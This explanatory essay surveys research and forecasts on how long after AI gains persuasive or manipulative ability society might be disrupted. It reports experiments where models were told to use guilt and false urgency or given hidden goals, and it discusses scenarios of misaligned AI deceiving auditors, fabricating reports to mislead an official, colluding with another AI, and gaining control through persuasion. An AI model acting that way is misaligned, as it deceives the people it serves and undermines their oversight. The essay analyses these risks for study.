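# How long after AI learns to manipulate people would society be disrupted?

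## What is being timed

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. It mostly involves large language models, programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can hold a written conversation on almost any subject. Researchers have tested how well these programs argue for a policy, sell a product or raise money for a charity. Governments, developers and academics worry that the same skill could swing an election, multiply fraud or leave people unsure whom to believe. These effects would not be immediate, because someone would first have to use the skill on enough people to affect society.

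The interval is the time from the capability date, when an AI system can first do a given social task at a stated level, to the disruption date, when that ability first causes a stated large-scale harm. Some people expect an interval of months, others expect decades or no disruption at all, and some think the damage builds up with no single date of disruption. They disagree partly about how the world works and partly because they are timing different things, and choosing a different task or harm can change the answer by years.

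### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence that changes a belief or an action. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI-driven persuasion, counts unintended influence too, since a chatbot can convince a user of something its designers never meant to convey. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who decided in 2022, after long conversations with the company's LaMDA model, that it was sentient.

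In the narrow sense, persuasion means giving someone reasons that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation means deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes the two by process. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, whereas manipulation gets around that scrutiny, for instance by playing on a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study counts deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, as a form of manipulation. It treats coercion, which removes options by force, and nudging, which changes how options are laid out, as separate categories.

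A charity fundraiser who cites the cost of a mosquito net and the number of lives it saves is persuading. If she invents a donor who will match every gift until midnight, she is deceiving. She can also manipulate without saying anything false, by finding out that the man at the door has just lost a child and exploiting his grief.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can wrong a person. Process harm occurs when manipulation overrides the person's own deliberation, which is bad in itself even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt works and the result goes against the person's interests. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, and prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Process harm starts with the first manipulative message, which leaves hardly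 any interval to measure, but large-scale disruption depends on outcomes.

The line between persuasion and manipulation is not sharp. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, gives emotional framing as a way to influence judgement without relying on the merits of an argument. But a photograph of a hungry child is both an emotional appeal and evidence, and people will disagree about whether showing it is manipulative.

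### Where the clock starts

A capability date needs a level of ability. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, offers four rough tiers:

- the median human
- the median professional at his or her own task, such as a salesperson making a sale
- the peak human, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy
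- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaningfully better than any of these in several important respects

Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, defined very broadly to include deception, building relationships, capturing attention and even discovering new ideologies.

Linch bases this guess less on the laboratory results, which alone would suggest a higher tier, than on the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in the real world. This is a reasonable way to judge present ability, since the laboratory set-ups are contrived, but a poor way to fix a capability date. If a lack of visible effects counts as evidence that the ability is missing, the capability date moves towards the disruption date, and the interval between them is short by construction. The capability date needs a test that does not depend on what has happened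 to society.

Several such tests exist, and they give different dates because they compare AI with different groups of people. *ChatGPT and Bard Responses to Polarizing Questions* (2023) describes earlier work in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote messages on an assault weapons ban, a carbon tax and paid parental leave. The messages persuaded readers about as well as messages by non-experts did. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on a newer model, compares the AI's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall. Under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance, the model's text "marginally crossed into medium risk". Spoken conversations with the AI shifted opinion only 65% as much as conversations with a human.

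In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues assigned 5,267 participants to a chatbot running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or a placebo. They found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people better than the video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation. These results do not establish a steady rise in AI's persuasive ability, because the opponents and formats changed along with the models. Beating a debater in a text chat does not show that a chatbot would beat a short campaign video.

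The capability date also depends on the audience and the task. Akbulut and colleagues ran the same kinds of test in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and results from India differed significantly from those of the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A capability date measured on British volunteers may therefore not hold in India. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. That is harder than changing someone's view of a tax, and it would have its own capability date.

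### Where the clock stops

A changed national election result is the easiest end point to date, though not the easiest to prove, because someone would have to show that the other side would have won without the AI. Experiments measure a persuasive effect, which is the average shift, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group. This doesn't directly show how many votes would change, since a voter whose agreement with a policy rises from 20 to 30 has moved ten points but may well vote as before. A small shift can decide a close race but not a landslide, so two countries with identical technology could have very different disruption dates by luck. The persuader might be an open campaign or an influence operation, which is a covert, organised attempt to sway public opinion, usually by a state or a hired firm.

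Mass fraud depends less on exceptional persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that scams and disinformation have long been limited by the number of people available to carry them out, and a system no more persuasive than an ordinary person could remove that limit by running thousands of conversations at once. But fraud, unlike an election, has no fixed date. Losses rise from year to year, so the date of disruption depends on the threshold chosen, such as a doubling of a country's annual losses.

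It is hard even to set a threshold for the loss of shared trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an erosion of public trust in information systems among the possible harms of AI manipulation. But trust also declines for many other reasons, so a fall in the survey figures would not show that AI was the cause. Akbulut and colleagues also allow that small harms to individuals might add up to a large harm to society, in which case no single event would mark the end of the interval.

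The most extreme end point is that humans lose control to AI, which could happen in two ways. Hackenburg and colleagues mention AI systems that have objectives at odds with their makers' and persuade the people who audit them. Such a system might need to convince only a handful of people, so it could skip most of the slow process of reaching the public. *Artificial Influence* describes a broader process, in which highly persuasive AI is everywhere and changes what people read and hear so much that humanity loses control of its own future. That process would have to reach an enormous number of people.

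When to start timing therefore depends on which disruption marks the end. Ordinary human ability to manipulate people, available cheaply and in bulk, might be enough for fraud, while persuading a suspicious auditor might take much greater ability. An interval measured from ordinary ability to loss of control will be long, and the AI will still be improving for much of it.

### The steps in between

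Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technology to its effects into stages adapted from the classic theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces a new method or capability, such as the large language model. Innovation turns it into a product people can use. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the same ideas, *AI as Normal Technology*, give the example of an AI code editor. Adoption is the decision of one person or organisation to use the technology, and diffusion is the social process by which adoption spreads. Diffusion begins with early users who learn by trying things out and continues with adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change around the technology.

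In political persuasion, the invention is a model that argues well. The innovation is a service that connects the model to a list of voters' phone numbers, and adoption begins when the first campaign buys that service. Diffusion is well advanced only when campaigns generally plan their budgets and staff around such services. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that making a product available is not the same as diffusion. Their evidence is that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

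These stages describe how a technology spreads, but the interval also has to include the harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) traces a causal chain from development through diffusion and use to initial harm and then wider impact. For persuasion, it helps to break the path into five steps.

Someone first adopts the system, perhaps a party, a criminal gang or a government. The system then has to reach people, and reach means how many people in a population it contacts, how often and for how long. It has to change those it reaches. The individual changes must then add up to something that matters at the scale of a country. Simple arithmetic connects these last three steps:

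average shift across the population = share of people reached × average persuasive effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign reaches 2% of the electorate, moves those people by 10 points on average, and half of the effect remains on polling day. The average shift across the electorate is 0.02 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.1 points. These figures are invented, but a real campaign's effect also depends on its reach, its persuasiveness and how long the effect lasts, so a very persuasive system can have almost no effect on a country. If the other side uses a similar system, the shift it produces must be subtracted.

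Defences are the remaining step, and they can act at any point. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses the word adaptation for measures that reduce the expected harm without changing the AI's capabilities or how widely they spread. A messaging platform might check identities before anyone receives a message, or a bank might delay a suspicious transfer after the victim has been deceived. Brakes are a broader category that covers anything that slows the path from capability to disruption, including law, cost, public distrust and the safeguards that developers build into their models. Open-weight models weaken those safeguards because their developers publish the parameters, which lets anyone run and retrain the model without them. If the brakes and defences hold indefinitely, disruption never happens, and an observer can only ever say that the interval is longer than the time elapsed so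 far.

### One election, several intervals

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a convenient example. The researchers first published their results in June 2026. When they contacted the participants again in September 2026, the earliest conversations were about ten months old. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that AI persuasion changes who wins control of Congress in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026.

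| Where the clock starts | Date | Time to 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI messages persuade about as well as non-experts' messages | July 2023 at the latest | More than three years |
| First conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | About a year |
| Publication of those experiments | June 2026 | About five months |
| Superhuman persuasion as Linch defines it | Not yet reached, on Linch's estimate | The clock has not started |

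The gap between five months and a year is only the delay between doing the research and publishing it. Even the earlier date is later than when the ability appeared, because the researchers tested models that already existed when the conversations began. An experiment shows only that an ability existed by a certain date, and the ability may be much older.

Counting from when AI matched laypeople, rather than from when it first beat experts, adds two years to the interval and places the presidential election of November 2024 inside it. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections and that this had not happened. People who date the ability to 2023 can read that as evidence of a slow process, but those who date it to the first victories over experts will answer that the 2024 election came too early to test anything.

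Every start date in the table that has already passed concerns open argument. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their AI persuaders to provide information, and the psychologist Stafford concludes in *Language models are persuasive*, a comment on earlier experiments, that the models persuade by citing evidence and making arguments, and that the familiar tricks of psychology matter less. This is close to persuasion in the narrow sense, but participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and listeners cannot properly reject a reason they cannot check.

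Manipulation itself has been tested much less, partly because researchers cannot ethically do real harm to their volunteers. In a rare attempt, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants either discuss a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read slanted information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second. Yet both versions influenced people on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The instruction to manipulate did increase the effect on one measure of belief about investments and one about supplements. How often a model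 uses manipulative cues is therefore a poor guide to how well they work, and cannot establish when AI becomes capable of manipulation. The funds and supplements were also fictitious, and people may be more careful with their own savings.

Researchers in Zurich ran a less scrupulous experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. According to Linch, they secretly used GPT-4o to run accounts that posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. The same model reached roughly the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, but there contractors rated the quality of written arguments, so the gap does not show how much the lying helped. Linch still finds the Zurich experiment more realistic than most, because people who use AI persuasion for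 illegitimate ends will lie too. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash.

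## The case for a short interval

The case for a short interval is that software gains users and reaches a mass audience far faster than earlier technologies did, and that an AI manipulating a few powerful people would not need a mass audience. Most people who make this case worry that humans will lose control to AI, so the disruption they have in mind is usually much bigger than a changed election result.

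### Early warnings

Around 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, wrote about what he called persuasion tools. Some analyse an audience or choose what it reads, while others talk to people directly or coach a human who does. He thought such tools could become powerful before AI was capable of much else, because weak versions already existed and improving them does not require general intelligence. They would also learn quickly, since a chatbot can learn from millions of conversations as they happen, while a propagandist in the 1930s had only late and noisy signals of whether a poster had worked. Still, Kokotajlo doubted that the tools would improve suddenly or massively, and he expected defences to improve as well. He worried that even a modest decline in public reasoning would leave society less able to deal with other dangers from AI.

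Beth Barnes made a fuller case in *Risks from AI persuasion* in late 2021, arguing that persuasion suits machine learning because a developer can measure success within minutes. With $100 million, a company could pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats and ask what they believed after each one. Because AI could not get that much practice at running a company, Barnes thought persuasive AI might shape society for several years before AI could make long-term plans. But she also saw a weakness in this kind of training, since what people say they believe right after a chat may not predict what they do later.

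Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a wider public in October 2023. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this could lead to some very strange outcomes, as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman was predicting which capability would come first, not how soon disruption would follow either one. If the strange outcomes need a generally intelligent AI to organise them, the interval will be longer the earlier AI learns to persuade.

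A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI and political power, disputes Altman's order. The commenter argues that evolution has long selected humans for persuasiveness but not for mathematical ability, so AI should overtake people in mathematics first. The commenter admits that the success of chatbots on r/ChangeMyView is hard to reconcile with this argument.

### Copies, channels and money

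Once a campaign has a persuasive model, it pays only for the computing to hold each extra conversation. Barnes thought the main limit on persuasion was a shortage of personal attention. Brief political messages rarely change anyone's loyalties. A friend or spouse probably has much more influence, but a party can't provide one for every voter. An AI companion could fill that role without being more persuasive than a human. Models can already be copied cheaply, but copying adds more relationships without making any of them develop faster, and Barnes's own test for a persuasive companion allowed it some months to form an emotional bond.

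The channels for manipulation already exist too. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for things like getting help with work or planning a holiday, and a developer can change what its chatbot tells them with a single update. Manipulation through chatbots could therefore begin without the delay that radio propagandists faced while households bought radios.

Altman described one way this could go wrong in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He said that if the whole world talks to one model, it might subtly convince people of something without intending to. Cowen replied that as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman hoped he was right. Only the developer of a popular model, or someone who controls the developer, could reach people this way. A campaign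 or a foreign government would still have to win people's attention itself.

There is also a financial incentive to develop persuasive AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where firms quickly learn which messages work. The propaganda figure is uncertain. They cite Barnes, who had suggested tens of billions and added that she had seen no estimate that seemed reliable. Her figure for digital advertising was roughly $400 billion in 2020, but a firm selling shoes has little use for a system that overturns political beliefs. Barnes also doubted that spending would readily turn into research. She pointed out that the drug industry is enormous, yet the AI company DeepMind developed AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes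 of proteins.

The case for a short interval doesn't depend on chatbots that charm people. A commenter on Barnes's essay described a scenario in which, by 2026, AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective, just by helping existing censors, speechwriters and recommendation systems do their jobs. The commenter supposed that each weekly hour of slanted material moved people two percentile points along the ideological spectrum in 2020, and that material made with the latest AI tools would move them four by 2025. The commenter called the scenario plausible and dangerous but gave no probability, and called for research to track the cost of censorship and the effect of propaganda over time.

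### A few people in the right places

Anyone can check today's computing costs, chatbot user numbers and advertising budgets, but the argument about powerful individuals is harder to check because it mostly concerns AI that does not exist yet.

An AI that wanted a company to skip a safety test might only have to convince the executive who signs it off. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* picks out the heads of AI companies as the obvious first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, they are fond of what they have made. An AI that won one of them over could reach the company's chatbot users and could hide spyware in the code that its models write for other firms. At least one such executive takes the possibility seriously. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that super-persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people and that he might be one of them, according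 to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

The word "slightly" in the essay's title refers to how little superiority an AI would need. It could choose one or more human proxies, help them gain power and concentrate on whichever of them made progress. People have taken over countries by persuasion and organisation before, and the essay names Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte. Although these men may have been lucky in their times, the essay argues that they also pursued power with unusual deliberation, that luck matters less to someone who backs many candidates, and that an AI could spend years failing until an opportunity came, as Lenin did until the First World War.

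This reply makes eventual success more plausible, but it doesn't support a short interval. Lenin led the Bolsheviks for fourteen years before they seized power in 1917. Hitler became chancellor more than thirteen years after joining his party, and even Bonaparte took about six years to rise from artillery captain to ruler of France. An AI might be quicker, but these examples give no reason to think so.

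The essay's main evidence is AI psychosis, a popular name for cases in which conversations with a chatbot draw someone into delusions. It treats these cases as proof that existing AI can get people to act against their own interests. Altman, who has an obvious stake, told Cowen it was "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". The essay concedes that the people affected are probably more mentally ill than average, but supposes that smarter models will have the same effect on healthier people. Even if they do, an executive with lawyers, rivals and a board is in a very different position from a vulnerable user alone with a chatbot.

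### Advice worth trusting

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, imagines an AI that has earned its influence, and rejects the usual picture of AI as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. In its scenario, a politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI wants to turn her against her longtime adviser, so it tells her that he is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed his absences. The AI fabricates a think-tank report showing that his foreign policy advice has been consistently wrong, and angry emails arrive from constituents, some of whom do not exist. When she asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the worst counterarguments it can find. She may hesitate, but the AI has been her most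 capable adviser and she has no particular reason to doubt it this time.

The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments may adopt AI slowly, but in January 2026 the US defence secretary announced that Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people may resist claims they have reason to dislike, but an official who distrusts a superb AI adviser will fall behind rivals who trust it. The third is that other people or other AIs may expose the adviser's lie, but the adviser also filters what the official reads, and a second AI might collude with it or never see the evidence.

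Only the point about adoption is based mainly on existing systems. The other points assume AIs that do every remote job better than humans, speed up AI research a hundredfold, try to deceive the people they advise, and face no countermeasures. The essay states these assumptions and suggests defences, such as denying the AI a memory shared across the whole government.

Much of the AI's influence in the politician's story comes from ordinary deference to a competent adviser, which takes no special skill with words. The manipulation comes when the AI fabricates a report and withholds the best counterarguments. Experiments in which a chatbot argues with strangers would therefore largely miss this ability. The AI can write a false report in minutes, but it needs a long record of good advice before the politician will believe it over an old colleague.

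### When it becomes too late to act

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asks what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone but could not run a civilisation without humans. Someone replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. In this scenario the persuasion might take very little time, but the visible disruption would come only after the robots were deployed.

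*The date of AI Takeover*, by Kokotajlo, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer do so significantly. That point might come years before AI visibly holds power. In one of his examples, AI is good at persuasion but not much else. Politics has become so tribal that governments and AI companies will not take the risks seriously, and ideological factions with more money, more data and better persuasion tools have captured their attention.

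Suppose, with invented dates, that AI becomes able to win over politicians in 2027, that by 2029 a government depends on it too heavily to restrict it, and that humans lose control in 2040. The interval is thirteen years, but people could prevent the loss of control only during the first two.

Barnes expected a similar threshold. Once persuasive systems are common enough, the people who control them can co-opt any scheme for certifying truthful AI. But if most people already rely on truthful assistants by then, those assistants can filter out the manipulation, so much depends on which kind of system spreads first.

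Nobody can observe the point of no return when it happens, so a year without visible harm could mean that there is plenty of time left or none. Kokotajlo also accepts that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and may already have begun to, in which case a single date is a simplification. His argument is a good reason to start work on defences early, but it does not show that visible harm will follow soon after the capability date.

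### Whether society pushes back in time

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that revolutions are common and that dictators have seized power and kept it for life. The essay grew out of a conversation with a skeptical friend, and these examples are its reply to his two objections. He thought the market for power was mostly efficient, which suggests that ambitious people have already taken the easy opportunities. He also thought that although a hacker can suddenly take over a computer, people notice when strange things happen, and they adapt and resist.

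One commenter adds that if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete for power, and power may be more evenly spread. That outcome is plausible for election campaigns, where both sides can buy similar tools. The argument is less reassuring if every official in a government takes advice from the same model.

Resistance could come too late if AI greatly speeds up technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once AI can replace human researchers, it will produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions keep thinking and making decisions at their usual pace. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If persuasion improved at that rate, a law that took five years to pass would arrive after the equivalent of fifty years of progress. This acceleration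 is a forecast, and without it lawmakers would have much more time.

Some resistance to manipulation doesn't require a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that once people know AI can argue for anything, they may become more sceptical of every argument, just as people who know about deepfakes can discount a photograph from a source they don't trust. This scepticism could slow manipulation almost immediately, although it would also stop people from listening to AI when it was right. On balance, they expect AI to improve human reasoning.

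So far there is little sign of mass persuasion by AI. Tadepalli, writing two weeks after the midterm elections of November 2026, found no evidence that AI persuasion had moved voters. This counts against the idea that cheap copies of an AI and willing buyers are enough to disrupt society quickly. It has little bearing on an AI that manipulates a few executives, because nobody would expect that to show up in election results.

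### How soon and how serious

People who argue that the interval would be short seldom say how short. Barnes did estimate how likely the technology was, though she called her figures "very made-up numbers". She considered what about $100 million of dedicated effort could make possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance of a system that would have a 50% chance of becoming a person's most trusted source of information, even after the person was warned that it might lie. She gave a 30% chance of a companion as influential as a charismatic, opinionated partner, and the same chance of an assistant that people would consult rather than their friends.

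Barnes expected persuasive AI to take several more years to spread and have an impact, so persuasion would matter on its own only if general AI developed fairly slowly. Otherwise, more capable systems would become the main concern before persuasive ones had spread. In her central scenario for ten years ahead, or about 2031, authoritarian states control their populations significantly more effectively. Democracies are more polarised, but only a small percentage of their people hold wild beliefs.

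She also judged the persuasion problem to be perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard danger of alignment failure, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Because the two overlap, she also estimated that about a quarter of the catastrophes resembling alignment failure might involve society-wide persuasion, and that almost all would involve some deception.

*My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates a comparable delay in employment, from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Persuasion might spread faster, because a propagandist does not have to fit the AI into an employer's routines or get a regulator's approval. But the essay's fastest case involves an AI that quickly becomes superintelligent at organising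 its own adoption, and no current chatbot can do that for a political campaign.

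## The case for a long interval

The case for a long interval is that people and organisations change their habits slowly, however fast AI improves, and that persuading large numbers of people is hard for anyone. Some who make this case expect disruption to come late, while others doubt it will come at all, a claim that needs different evidence.

### Capability is only the first stage

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the general argument that a long chain of causes connects a more capable AI to any effect on society, and that the benefits and harms arise only when someone deploys it. They restated the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that advances in capability follow a different logic from the spread of a technology, which depends on how fast people can change their behaviour. A developer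 can improve a model without waiting for anyone else, but a hospital that wants to diagnose patients with it has to retrain its doctors and consider malpractice claims.

Medicine is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors use AI, but that figure includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. A year later it apparently had only 200 million, because curious people had already tried it. Doubling in a year is still fast growth, and both examples predate the models that beat expert persuaders.

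Medicine is also an imperfect comparison for persuasion. Doctors have to decide to rely on AI, but when a chatbot sends voters a message, only the campaign or government behind it has to adopt the technology. A party that fears embarrassment may take years to do so, but a foreign intelligence service has fewer rules to satisfy, and the developer of a popular chatbot already has an audience.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, and they don't expect progress to stall. They therefore told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view just because GPT-5 had disappointed them. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself. They also decline to give dates. They say the world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025, and they think detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 are meaningful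 only to people who already expect superintelligence. They don't claim that slow effects are predictable, since AI companions and AI psychosis surprised most observers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. A slow start is consistent with either a slow process or an accelerating one. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they are relying on the causes of delay, such as regulation and habit, rather than on how gradual the effects have been so far. It is harder to say whether those causes would also restrain an AI that manipulates people.

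The writer Scott Alexander disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own self-interest, arguing that there was no evolutionary pressure to push human abilities to their limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes more from tools than from biology, so AI should be compared with trained people using their own tools, including AI. They explain why simple tools can achieve almost all the accuracy possible in forecasting, but they don't offer a similar explanation for persuasion.

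*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) came closest to testing the prediction. It found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But the donations were fractions of a pound, as Linch points out, and giving a few pence to charity is hardly against anyone's interests.

### Minds that are hard to change

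Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that prominent people overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections, and that decades of research on human persuasion explain why. In the democracies they write about, voters come to a campaign with party loyalties that often formed early in life, and they seek out news sources they already agree with and trust.

Political campaigns spend heavily to persuade voters, and the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Yet when the political scientists Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections, they found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. Nine more experiments of their own also averaged zero. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only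 small effects on turnout. Commercial advertising is not much more effective, since a firm that spends 1% more on it typically sells about 0.1% more.

Simon and Altay accept that people sometimes change their minds quickly. Almost everyone believed the news that Queen Elizabeth II had died, because they trusted journalists and the journalists agreed. People also change their answer to a logic problem when they are clearly shown that it is wrong. But people trusted AI much less than they trust journalists and scientists. In a 2024 survey, 27% of people trusted AI for news and information about politics, and 7% used it for that purpose. Simon and Altay expect this trust to grow as models become more accurate.

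They also doubt that tailoring messages to each voter will help much. In one set of experiments, messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader were persuasive, but not significantly more so, in the statistical sense, than its generic messages. Good tailoring needs detailed, current data, which parties often lack, and voters dislike messages that seem to know too much about them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports that a later study of 19 language models also found that personalisation did little. This weakens one common reason for expecting AI to transform campaigns.

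Simon and Altay respond directly to Barnes, who thought an AI companion might influence people as much as a friend or spouse does. They point out that there is little evidence of people changing their politics to match a partner's. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who share their views, and when partners grow more alike, shared circumstances such as children or a mortgage may explain it better than persuasion. They suggest an AI companion would be more likely to adopt its user's opinions than to change them. But an AI company could give millions of companions the same political aim, whereas spouses rarely try to convert each other on behalf of a third party. Simon and Altay say they can't rule this out, although they expect people would notice all but the subtlest attempts and a backlash would follow.

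One part of their case is now out of date. In July 2025 they wrote that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. AI has since been more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversation, a result Simon now says he would have been sceptical of five years ago. The older field experiments, which found an average effect of zero, tested human campaigners and conventional advertisements. A better persuader might have a larger effect, but it is uncertain whether it would get the chance to persuade people.

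### Getting a hearing

In his September 2026 essay, Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing their existing view is harder still. Researchers get people's attention by paying them to talk to a chatbot. Voters aren't paid to answer a campaign's text messages, which compete with everything else on their phones. AI makes these messages cheaper to write, but voters have no more time to read them than before.

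Scarce attention may hurt AI persuaders more than human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found converging evidence that AI's advantage came from quickly producing larger quantities of information. When they limited the AI to human reply speed and message length, expert debaters they had coached could tie with it. AI therefore loses much of its advantage with a voter who reads two lines of text and puts the phone away. Even an AI that only ties with coached experts is useful to a campaign, because the campaign can run many copies of it at once.

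Linch likewise thinks, with moderate uncertainty, that AI beats professionals in the laboratory but probably not in the world. In the experiments, participants discussed a topic chosen in advance in a single session, and the main trials gave the AI 8 to 15 minutes to change their minds. Salespeople and diplomats also have to find the right person, build a relationship and choose when to ask for something. But Linch thinks experiments can also understate what AI can do, because academic work lags behind the newest models and few experiments get the most out of the models they use.

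### Small, delayed and cancelled effects

People who expect little disruption often conflate small, delayed and cancelled effects. An effect is small if AI barely changes the people it reaches, even when everyone uses it. It is delayed if AI changes people substantially but takes a long time to reach many of them. It is cancelled if opposing sides use AI to change people by similar amounts in opposite directions.

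An observer could easily confuse them. For example, suppose that all of the persuasive effect lasts until polling day and that a party's AI reaches no one twice.

| Claim | First election | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Reaches 100% of voters, moves each by 0.1 points: shift of 0.1 | Still 0.1 |
| Delayed | Reaches 2%, moves each by 5 points: shift of 0.1 | Reaches 40%: shift of 2 |
| Cancelled | Each side reaches 40%, moves each by 5 points: net shift of 0 | Still 0, unless one side gains an advantage |

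Researchers who looked only at the first election would see almost no effect in every case. To tell the cases apart, they would have to count the people the AI contacted and follow them.

Only arguments that disruption will be delayed bear on the length of the interval, because if AI's effect is small and stays small, disruption never comes. The strongest support for the claim that the effect will stay small is the long history of professional persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that language models will add a negligible amount to what advertisers, campaigners and governments have spent decades refining. It also considers the opposite possibility, that people come to treat models as colleagues or partners and defer to them.

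Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that disruption would be delayed, while Simon and Altay mainly argue that the effect would be small. But Simon and Altay's argument about trust also partly supports a delay, because they expect people to trust AI more in future. If people ignore a chatbot's political advice mainly because they don't trust it yet, the effect may grow even if the chatbot's arguments don't improve.

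Competitors' gains from AI can also cancel out in other fields. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide describes how AI makes lawyers and scientists more productive but also intensifies the competition between them, so society gains little. Two parties with equally good chatbots could likewise spend more and more on persuading voters without changing who wins. This requires both sides to have similar tools and similar access to voters, which a government that controls the media can prevent. Even if the messages don't change the election result, voters who receive twice as many manipulative messages may trust politicians less.

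### Tadepalli's missing evidence

Tadepalli argues more directly that if every campaign and intelligence agency can buy superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but he can't find them. His claim covers only AI that communicates information and opinions directly, which is what the experiments measure, not cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

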